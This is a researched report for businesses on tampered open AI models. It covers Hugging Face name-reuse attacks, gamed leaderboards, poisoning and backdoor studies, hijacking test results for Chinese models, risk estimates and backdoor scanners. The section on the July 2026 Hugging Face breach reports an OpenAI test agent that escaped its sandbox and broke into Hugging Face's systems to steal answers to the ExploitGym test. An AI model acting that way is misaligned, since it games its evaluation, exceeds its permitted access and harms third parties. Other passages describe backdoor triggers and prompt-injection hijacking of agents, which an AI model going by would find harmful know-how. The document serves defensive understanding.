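Programs often download models from Hugging Face using only the model's full name, which consists of the publisher's account name and the model's own name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name. An attacker could then upload a harmful model under the original full name, and any program still using that name would download the harmful model.

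A deleted model normally causes an error, so somebody has a chance to notice. Transfers are more dangerous. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Software that uses the old name keeps working even after the old account disappears, so nobody has a reason to update it. But if an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the software loads the attacker's model instead.

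Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented dental company whose model finds cavities in patients' images. The dentist's software would start using the attacker's model even though nobody at the practice, or even at the software company, had chosen it. The same could happen through thousands of real open-source projects that contain reusable names, including some well-known projects.

Unit 42 found the same problem in two cloud catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which listed models whose original publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names for each service and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed these models from the catalogues, they gained access to the machines running them, though on Google's service that access was limited to an isolated container. The researchers then removed the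 harmful code.

After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared, and it now blocks their deployment. This addresses the weakness in Google's catalogue, but not in a small vendor's product that still downloads a model from Hugging Face under an old name. These were demonstrations. To copy them, an attacker would need to find an abandoned name that businesses still use, which takes some searching but no skill in training models.

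#### Gamed leaderboards

People also choose models from leaderboards, which rank them by test scores or by users' votes. Suri and colleagues examined 24 leaderboards and found that 13 accepted models from outsiders. Many also published their test questions, and one of them, MTEB, let people submit scores they had calculated themselves.

An attacker can raise a model's test score by training it on the published questions. On leaderboards that rely on votes, users compare answers from two unnamed models, so the attacker has to recognise the tampered model's answers to vote for them. Suri and colleagues used one training method to teach a model the harmful behaviour while keeping it generally useful and either raising its test score or making its answers recognisable. They tried it on models that generate text, speech and images, and on models that turn text into numbers for search, and found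 that the tampered models could still rank highly.

Most backdoor experiments assume that the victim downloads the model, and a high ranking could make that happen. An attacker could reach a high ranking more easily by starting from a good open model, because the altered copy keeps most of the original's ability. However, no public case seems to show a criminal spreading a tampered model this way. Inflating a download count, as the makers of the fake OpenAI release apparently did, takes less work than winning a benchmark.

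### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Even an official download would be unsafe if somebody altered the files on Hugging Face itself. An intruder broke into the company's internal systems in July 2026. Five days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was an AI agent running on models OpenAI was testing. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling the incident "possibly the first of its kind".

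OpenAI had given the agent a test called ExploitGym, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws. The agent apparently worked out that Hugging Face might have the solutions and set out to steal them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent escaped from its restricted test environment through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing software packages. It then used an unsecured program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for the main attack.

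From there it sent Hugging Face a dataset with malicious code hidden in it. Hugging Face's dataset-processing system ran the code, which gave the agent a way in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent then collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed.

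Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and said it had checked its own software packages and found them clean. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. The agent also read some records of search queries.

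Hugging Face has an incentive to reassure its users, and its account covers only the actions it could recover. But the account is plausible, because the agent was looking for answers to a test, and changing a popular model would not have helped it find them. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, as saying that whenever the agent tried a destructive command on the cloud systems, it only simulated the result.

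It isn't clear whether a criminal with the same stolen keys could have replaced a public model's files. If so, altering a few of the 200 most downloaded models could have reached far more businesses than all the known lookalikes combined, including firms that had carefully chosen the official version.

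## When the original developer is the source of the problem

A firm that downloads the official release avoids tampering by third parties, but it still has to trust the company that trained the model. That company controlled every step of the training, so it could have planted a backdoor more easily than any outsider. For many firms, this now means deciding whether to trust a Chinese developer, because the strongest open models come from China. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, describes the Beijing company's model as probably the most capable open model at its release in June.

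The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (April 2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". It complained that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China and that its model covertly censors information. A firm that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines avoids the first problem but not the second, because the censorship is in the weights.

Arguments about Chinese models often mix up three problems. The developer plants a backdoor to harm some of its users. Political slant or censorship is also deliberate, but its purpose is to control what the model writes about subjects such as Taiwan. A weakness is something the developer failed to prevent, such as a tendency to write insecure code or to obey instructions hidden in an email.

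A firm should care whether its model has a backdoor, a weakness or a slant, because different people can take advantage of each. Using a backdoor reliably requires knowing the trigger. Any criminal can exploit a weakness, even with no connection to the developer. Slant can make answers misleading, but it doesn't usually let anyone into the firm's systems.

Censorship of particular topics and backdoors can look alike from the outside. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) groups them together. The earlier definition of a backdoor also fits censorship, with the sensitive topic as the trigger, and it does not depend on the developer's intent.

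### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The best-known case that could be mistaken for a backdoor comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks. The system message described whom the code was for, such as a healthcare provider, and sometimes added a place or group, such as Tibet or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. Each model attempted every task five times with each of 121 descriptions, producing 30,250 answers, and another language model scored the answers for security.

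DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the system message contained no sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the increase is 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred.

The Tibet figure is less reliable than it looks. It is based on 250 answers, which gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way, and CrowdStrike chose to highlight it from among 121 combinations. The model that scored the answers was only 91% accurate when the researchers compared it with a person's scores on 85 answers. But CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several of the descriptions, including mentions of Uyghurs and the Falun Gong, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

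In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web app about Uyghurs, with user accounts and an administration panel. DeepSeek-R1 built one, but anyone could open it, including the panel, without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. Websites it built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for the Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't have caused the refusals.

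CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things. The association may then have affected the code it writes, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this.

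The small size of the effect also suggests an accident. About 70% of the flawed answers in the Tibet case would have been expected even without the word "Tibet", whereas many of the laboratory backdoors described earlier worked more than 90% of the time. A saboteur might prefer an effect small enough to pass for chance, but would be unlikely to tie it to some of the first words a Western researcher would try.

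Political slant isn't limited to Chinese models either. Uren (2025) discussed the study alongside Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, under the headline "DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line". A dental practice is unlikely to mention Tibet to a programming assistant, but a small web agency with a Uyghur charity among its clients has more reason to worry, whether or not anyone at DeepSeek intended the effect.

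### What government testers found

CAISI has published findings on several Chinese models, one of them jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model | Published | What the testers reported on | Main result on security or slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, political slant | Much easier to hijack than leading US models |
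| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, censorship | Heavy censorship in Chinese, little in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards against misuse | Resisted every public hijacking attack tried |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hacking skill, safeguards against misuse | Safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks |

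The most important result for an ordinary business concerns hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This can happen without anyone at DeepSeek having planned it. If the property manager let such an agent read tenants' emails and send replies, anyone who could email the office could try to hijack it.

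R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around refusals, compared with 8% for the US models. This matters more to a firm that puts a chatbot on its public website than to one whose staff are the only users.

The political slant was small in English. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. On a later, larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly. A wholesaler that uses either model to write delivery notices in English is unlikely to notice the slant.

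CAISI isn't neutral. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary declared that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published the DeepSeek results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction that treated the results as proof that "PRC models are easier to subvert", meaning Chinese models in general.

CAISI's later work indicates that the DeepSeek result applies to particular models from 2025, not to every Chinese developer's models. Its testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each model and task, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models, though not as long as closed American ones. The GLM-5.2 result was itself soon out of date, because Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, the standards agency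 that houses CAISI.

The two newest DeepSeek and Kimi evaluations are less useful to a cautious buyer. CAISI reported only on the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures how well the model can attack computers when a user tells it to, which is a danger more to other people than to the firm running the model.

CAISI's published findings on these models don't mention a deliberate backdoor or describe a search for one. The lack of a reported backdoor is weak evidence that there isn't one. CAISI's duties include assessing security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' AI, and its superiors would have been eager to announce a backdoor if it had found one.

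### How an honest developer could publish a backdoored model

A developer can unknowingly release a backdoored model if an attacker has planted poisoned text on web pages. Those pages can end up in the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models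 to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text, a share used in earlier research, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

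The payload was harmless gibberish, which Anthropic says the team chose partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Developers normally train a model much further before release, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive that. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Anthropic also doubts that needing so few documents helps attackers much, since their main difficulty was always getting text into the training data.

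Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They simulated the process on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software reduced the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the usual quality filters:

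$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

About one attempt in 750 would succeed, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider possible with automated posting.

A more harmful payload seems to need far more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion weights from scratch, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that work through typed commands. The poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and stated in ordinary prose that a certain command belonged with a certain trigger. One trigger was a folder name containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a victim's computer without the attacker putting it there.

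The backdoor survived the clean training. On 92.7% of requests containing such a folder name, the largest model produced a command to download and run the attacker's script in at least one of 32 attempts. That rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The model almost never produced the command without a trigger, and it scored about the same as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests.

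That result took about 500,000 poisoned documents. Someone relying on comments would have to post on nearly 400 million pages, at the inclusion rate Graf and colleagues estimated. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests. The folder name worked much better, but Hu and colleagues didn't try smaller amounts with it, so the minimum for that trigger could be far lower. An attacker with a large website might also do better than one who posts comments.

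The two studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one brand over another, and found that later training removed more of the effect in larger models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor. This may be because ordinary training constantly adjusts a model's general preferences but rarely includes the backdoor's trigger. Neither study tested models close to the size of a flagship model, so how far either trend continues is unknown.

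Some people are already trying to poison the web in protest against AI, using tools that feed corrupted text to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines these tools and online discussions about them. In 11 threads, people asserted that the text would get past developers' filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. Degrading a model is much easier than making it steal from its users.

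Poisoning the web is also a slow and unreliable way for a thief to make money. The text has to be online before a developer collects it, perhaps many months before any firm uses the model, and the thief can't choose which developer will collect it. Avoiding Chinese models gives a firm little protection against this, since American and Chinese developers can collect the same poisoned page.

### Whether a developer would plant one on purpose

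A developer that wanted a backdoor would have none of these difficulties. It could train the behaviour in directly, test that it survived, and publish the model under a name people trust. A government could order a developer to do this, and might find the backdoor very useful if programmers in many countries used the model as a coding agent. If the backdoor added subtle security flaws to generated code, the developer could plausibly call them a mistake, as the behaviour CrowdStrike found probably was.

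Open release also makes a backdoor hard to remove. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI could return everyone to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

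But the same permanence preserves the evidence, because researchers can keep examining the published file for years with methods that didn't exist at its release. If they had a 5% chance of finding a backdoor each year, the chance over ten years would be about 40%. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a release that made independent safety research possible. A company that runs a closed service can give one customer a harmful answer and leave no copy of the altered model for anyone to study, so a spy agency with influence over a developer might well prefer to use the developer's app or API rather than its published model.

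The developer would also have a lot to lose. CAISI's report puts Z.ai's stock market value at about $65 billion in July 2026, on revenue of $105 million the year before. Nearly all of that value depends on future customers, and many would go elsewhere if someone proved the company had attacked its users. Other Chinese developers would probably suffer too.

This argument assumes that people inspect flagship models carefully, but they may not. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most closely studied open models, yet CrowdStrike published its findings ten months after the release, even though the words it tested were easy to guess. A narrow trigger, such as the name of one defence supplier's internal project, could stay hidden for much longer.

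There is no public evidence that any major developer, Chinese or American, has deliberately put a harmful backdoor in an official open release. If one exists, whoever planted it would probably want it to stay inactive at dental practices and property managers, because every unnecessary activation would risk detection. The weaknesses that CAISI measured, by contrast, are present no matter who uses the model. For a firm that wants an agent to read its email, a model's hijacking test results are a better guide than its country of origin.

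## What a tampered model could cost a business

A tampered model does no damage until its payload reaches something the firm cares about. With an altered template or a backdoor in the weights, whether this happens depends on who can trigger it and what the firm lets the model do.

### Who can make the trigger appear

Some triggers, such as the biblical English that Wei and colleagues tested, have to come from the attacker, who must first find a firm that runs the model. The property manager doesn't advertise which model drafts its replies. An attacker could email the trigger to thousands of offices, but those emails would have to get past the same spam filters as phishing.

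Other triggers appear in everyday work without an attacker having to insert them. Besides biblical English, Wei and colleagues used legal language as a trigger, and a model with that trigger would react to nearly every lease the property manager gave it. The phrase "What is", which one attacker used in November 2026, is even more common.

Testers are likely to set off a common trigger early, so it suits a thief who wants to steal passwords quickly. A trigger that only the attacker would send can stay hidden for years, but it is most useful against a chosen victim, and attackers seldom single out an ordinary business.

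Public chatbots are an exception because anyone can type into them. An attacker could try the trigger on thousands of company websites and see which ones react to it.

### Four ways to use the same model

Suppose four firms download the same tampered model. The first uses it to summarise documents on a computer with no internet connection, the second to answer customers' questions, the third to screen orders for fraud, and the fourth to write software as an agent with shell access, which lets it run commands on the computer.

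| Use | Who could supply the trigger | What the payload could reach | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summariser | Whoever writes the documents | The summary | A bad decision |
| Customer chatbot | Any visitor | The conversation and any records the chatbot can look up | Customers' data, or customers sent to a fraudulent page |
| Fraud classifier | Whoever places the order | The decision to approve it | Goods or money |
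| Coding agent with shell access | Whoever can add text to the project, or nobody if the trigger is common | Files, passwords and cloud accounts | Stolen accounts, and possibly ransomware |

The summariser can't send anything out, so a backdoor can only change what people read. A wholesaler could still lose money if its staff paid invoices from the model's summaries, because a changed account number would send the payment to a thief. The change would have no effect if staff paid using saved supplier details.

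An "offline" model often runs on a company computer that is still connected to the internet. Malicious code on that computer can send out passwords, whatever the firm uses the model for. Even on a disconnected machine, it could delete or encrypt files.

To show customers a fake payment link, an attacker usually needs a trigger that customers would type themselves, such as a question about refunds. If only the attacker knew the trigger, only the attacker would see the link. A secret trigger is useful if the chatbot can look up orders, because the attacker could use it to make the model ignore an instruction to show each customer only their own records. This attack would fail if the database enforced that rule itself.

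A classifier only produces a label, but a business may ship goods based on it. Laboratory agents have edited an image-safety model to return "safe" on command. As an invented example, suppose the wholesaler ships $800 of goods on credit for every order its model approves, and chases unpaid bills after 30 days. A fraudster who got one false order past the model each day would take $24,000 of goods before anyone checked. The loss depends on the size of each order and how soon somebody checks. Network security tools wouldn't detect this, because no data leaves the firm. However, the fraudster would have to know which model the wholesaler used, and might find it easier to order under a stolen identity.

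The coding agent is the most dangerous of the four. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the risk changes once a model can read files, retrieve passwords, run code and move money, possibly before a person can step in.

The Miasma worm of June 2026 gives an idea of what such an agent could reach, although it spread through software projects and didn't involve a tampered model. According to NSFOCUS, it searched developers' computers for keys to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts, access tokens for publishing software, and data saved in browsers. It also planted a decoy token and threatened to erase the developer's files if anyone cancelled that token. A dental practice has no developer's computer, but the web agency that runs its booking page probably has one, and the practice's passwords may be on it.

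Insurance claims give a rough idea of what a serious break-in costs. The insurer At-Bay put its average claim at $221,000 and its average ransomware claim at $508,000, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. Firms don't usually claim for small incidents, so these averages overstate the cost of a typical one.

A firm that caught the problem early would mainly pay for the clean-up. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake OpenAI release to wipe the computer and replace every password and key stored on it. The program also stole session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. A thief can use those to get past a second login check, so changing passwords isn't enough. The clean-up might take a small office a few days, provided nobody had used the stolen passwords yet.

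### A worked estimate

Take a firm that tries 20 community models a year and picks them at random from uploads like those in Ali and Case's first scan. That scan found two live attacks among 105,000 models, so the firm's chance of meeting one in a year is about

$$
20 \times \frac{2}{105{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}600}
$$

If all 41 malicious models in the scan count, including those that were probably tests, the chance is

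$$
20 \times \frac{41}{105{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{128}
$$

Twenty models is a lot for an ordinary business to try. A property manager who tries one a year has a 1 in 52,500 chance of encountering a live attack.

Downloading a malicious model doesn't always lead to harm. A fuller estimate is

$$
P(\text{harm}) \approx n \times r \times a \times v
$$

where *n* is the number of models the firm tries, *r* is the share that are malicious, *a* is the chance that the payload runs, and *v* is the chance that it then reaches something valuable before anyone stops it. Nobody has measured *a* or *v* for small firms, so the percentages below are guesses. All the rows assume 20 models a year.

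| Assumptions | *r* | *a* | *v* | Chance of harm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 2 in 105,000 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 10,500 |
| Current software on a separate test computer | 2 in 105,000 | 10% | 20% | 1 in 131,000 |
| Old software on an everyday office computer | 2 in 105,000 | 90% | 90% | 1 in 3,200 |
| Live attacks from both periods of the scan | 4 in 329,164 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 16,500 |
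| Every malicious model counts as a live attack | 41 in 105,000 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 510 |

If each harmful incident cost $221,000, the expected cost would be about $21 a year in the middle case, about $68 for the office with old software, and about $430 in the last row. These amounts would justify a little care in choosing a model, but not an expensive security product.

#### Why real choices are not random

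Businesses don't pick models at random, and how they choose could change the estimate more than anything in the table. Downloading only from original developers avoids nearly all of these uploads, but a firm that tries whatever is trending may be much more likely to encounter an attack than if it chose at random.

The four live attacks in the estimated rate don't include the most widely downloaded attack of 2026, a fake OpenAI release that reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. ModelShield would probably have missed the release's Windows malware.

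If convincing imitations made the firm 100 times as likely to pick a live attack as a random draw would, the risk in the middle case would rise to about 1 in 105 a year, or roughly $2,100 in expected annual losses. The factor of 100 is invented, but it doesn't seem absurd for someone who follows the trending list. By comparison, going from the most careful to the least careful values of *a* and *v* in the table raises the risk about 40 times.

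#### Backdoors in the weights

The estimate also leaves out backdoors in the weights. ModelShield runs each model on made-up input, and a backdoored model produces ordinary output unless that input contains its trigger. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield can also miss malicious code that runs only after a particular input or a delay.

Nobody knows how many community models have such a backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 does. A firm that tried 20 models in a year would have a 1 in 500 chance of getting a backdoored one. If the trigger had a 10% chance of appearing in the firm's work, and the triggered model only drafted letters and so had a 5% chance of causing a real loss, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000.

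For an unsupervised coding agent, both chances might be 90%, which gives a risk of about 1 in 600. The true rate of backdoors could be far higher or lower than one in 10,000, but with these guesses the coding agent would be about 160 times as risky as the letter-writer whatever the rate was. A firm can decide what the model is allowed to do even though it can't find out the rate.

### Documented losses

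No public report seems to name a business that lost money to a tampered model, and no insurer seems to have described a claim for such a loss. The closest known case is the nine machines that mined cryptocurrency for about six minutes. HiddenLayer's account of the fake OpenAI release describes a working password stealer but doesn't identify any victims.

The cyber insurer Resilience recorded no losses from AI-specific attack methods in the first half of 2026, according to Mixides (2026). These methods included "model exploitation", misuse of agents, and prompt injection (the method behind hijacking). Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) adds that no claim from those months pointed to a fully automated attack, though it calls this "a gap that won't last". An insurer has little reason to play down new dangers to its customers, so the report of no losses is fairly believable.

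This evidence is limited because it covers only one insurer's customers and a period that ended before the attacks of late 2026. Insurers may also record a loss from a tampered model under a different cause. The program in the fake OpenAI release looked for the files that let a computer log in to a company's VPN, which staff usually use to connect from home. If a criminal used those files a month later to install ransomware, the insurer would probably record a VPN break-in. At-Bay traced 73% of ransomware intrusions with a known entry point to VPNs, and investigators probably couldn't always tell where the thief got the login.

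The lack of insurance claims is good evidence that backdoored models weren't causing large, obvious losses at insured firms in early 2026. It is weaker evidence that ordinary malware delivered with a model wasn't causing such losses.

### Why attackers mostly use other routes

Criminals already have methods that work on almost any firm. In 87% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, attackers got in through remote access services, including VPNs. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) reports that known software flaws that firms hadn't fixed caused 7% of Resilience's losses in the first half of 2026, more than any other technical cause.

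Phishing and stolen passwords also have a much larger pool of possible victims. If only about 2% of businesses run a stranger's copy of a model, as the earlier rough estimate suggests, an attacker who relies on such copies can't reach the other 98%.

#### Malicious software packages

The closest comparison is with malicious software packages. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download and build into their own products. In May, JFrog (2026) announced that it had counted 177,000 new malicious packages in 2025, compared with 495 malicious models. According to JFrog's full report, npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, accounted for 171,592 of these packages, or about 350 for every malicious model.

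That ratio is a poor guide to danger, as JFrog points out. A single campaign published about 80,000 of the npm packages, nearly half the total, and they did nothing directly to users. In another campaign, eight packages leaked 83,000 passwords, keys and other secrets. The 495 models may also include many tests. JFrog says they carried live payloads, but they make up about 35 in every 100,000 new models, close to the rate of 39 in Ali and Case's first scan, and most of the models counted in that scan were not live attacks.

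How much companies use each kind of download probably matters more. npm accounted for a third of all traffic on JFrog's platform in 2025, while Hugging Face's share rounded to zero. The median customer brought in 509 new packages that year. JFrog's customers are mostly companies that write software, and their tools fetch many packages automatically, including ones that no programmer chose. A firm usually chooses a model deliberately, and not very often.

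#### The Miasma worm

The Miasma worm shows another advantage of attacking packages, which is that attackers can use what they steal in one attack to carry out the next. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the company's part of the attack to a malicious code editor add-on. The add-on gave the attackers access to a GitHub account, which they used to put harmful code into 32 npm packages. The worm then used passwords and keys from each infected computer to alter more projects. NSFOCUS counted over 473 affected packages across more than 100 organisations.

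The attackers could also reuse credentials they had stolen earlier. NSFOCUS reports that the account used to attack Microsoft's projects in June had also been used to contaminate a Microsoft package 17 days earlier, and that either Microsoft hadn't replaced the account's access token or the new one had been stolen too. In a later wave, on 24 June, the attackers took over one programmer's npm account and updated more than 20 package versions in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code*. The tampered models found so far had no comparable way to spread, and mostly reached new users only when someone downloaded them.

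Not every affected organisation lost money. Red Hat found none of the harmful code in its products and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Counts of affected organisations can exaggerate the damage from packages, just as download counts can exaggerate the damage from models.

#### What would make models the better route

Criminals may spread malware through models even if other routes work better, because once they have a working password stealer, putting it on a model hub as well takes little extra effort. HiddenLayer found that the fake OpenAI release shared a server with malware from an earlier campaign, which had used an npm package with a misspelt name. The same group may have run both campaigns.

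Backdoors in the weights take more effort, so attackers would need to gain more from them. They would become more attractive if many small firms let the same few agent programs run commands without approval. Better defences elsewhere could also push attackers towards models. JFrog counted 19 malicious packages in 2025 on NuGet, a site for Microsoft-related software, down from 671 the year before. It thinks Microsoft's efforts to detect them may be part of the reason. If npm had a similar drop, a backdoor that malware scanners can't detect would be worth more to attackers.

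Stolen publishing accounts would change the threat most quickly. JFrog found 524 Hugging Face access tokens that people had accidentally left in public files, and 454 of them (87%) still worked. Some tokens only let the holder read files, but others could let a thief replace a popular publisher's model rather than imitate it.

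## Whether a buyer can detect tampering or limit its effects

A firm can check a model before using it, limit what the model can do, or both. Tools for finding malicious code exist, although file scanners raise many false alarms. A chat template is plain text, so someone can read it. Backdoors in the weights are harder to find because a person can't read the weights that way and the firm doesn't know the trigger. Researchers have built several detectors, and some work well on small models, but the property manager's contractor couldn't yet rely on any of them.

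### Searching for an unknown trigger

Microsoft's scanner, designed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training examples. Backdoored models memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generates the message that would follow. This message is often a poisoned example with the trigger in it. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its words, and collects the fragments that keep recurring.

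Each fragment could contain the trigger. The scanner puts short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary questions and combines three measurements into a score. In simplified notation:

$$
S(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)
$$

Here *x* is the candidate trigger, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each measurement counts. *A* measures attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones. In a backdoored model, attention links the trigger's words strongly to one another but only weakly to the question that follows. *H* is the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. *D* measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger, so the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's answers.

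In models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

Microsoft says a useful scanner must make no assumptions about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Its own scanner doesn't quite meet this standard, because the last step tests for a particular kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one test for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that steals passwords through a tool would need a third. They also concentrated on fixed triggers, and a trigger such as biblical English has no single phrase for the model to repeat.

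The scanner also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. Tanveer tried a smaller version of the first step on two backdoored models. The one backdoored through training produced its hidden phrase in 31 of 39 outputs. The one backdoored by editing its weights directly never produced its phrase, presumably because it had no poisoned examples to memorise.

Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, inserts rare tokens into typical prompts and checks whether the model's reply contains a request for an action, such as starting a program or downloading a file. It does not carry out the request. In a test of 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

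A contractor who rejected only the models labelled as backdoored would have caught four of the five with no false alarms, which is a decent result, but would have installed the fifth. Rejecting every suspicious model as well would have left nothing to use. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of these models, so the scanner may do worse on others.

The hardware used for a scan also matters. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, describes a model that did nothing harmful on an Nvidia processor but ran a command on an Apple one, because the two processors round numbers slightly differently. A hub that scanned the file by running it on Nvidia servers could easily miss the backdoor. CertiK recommends auditing a model on the hardware that will run it, which is easier for an office with one computer than for a hub with millions of users.

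### Comparing a model with one the buyer trusts

Many downloads are altered copies of well-known models, so a buyer can compare the copy with the original. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 hardly affected ordinary answers but was obvious in such a comparison, because the change to one row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average.

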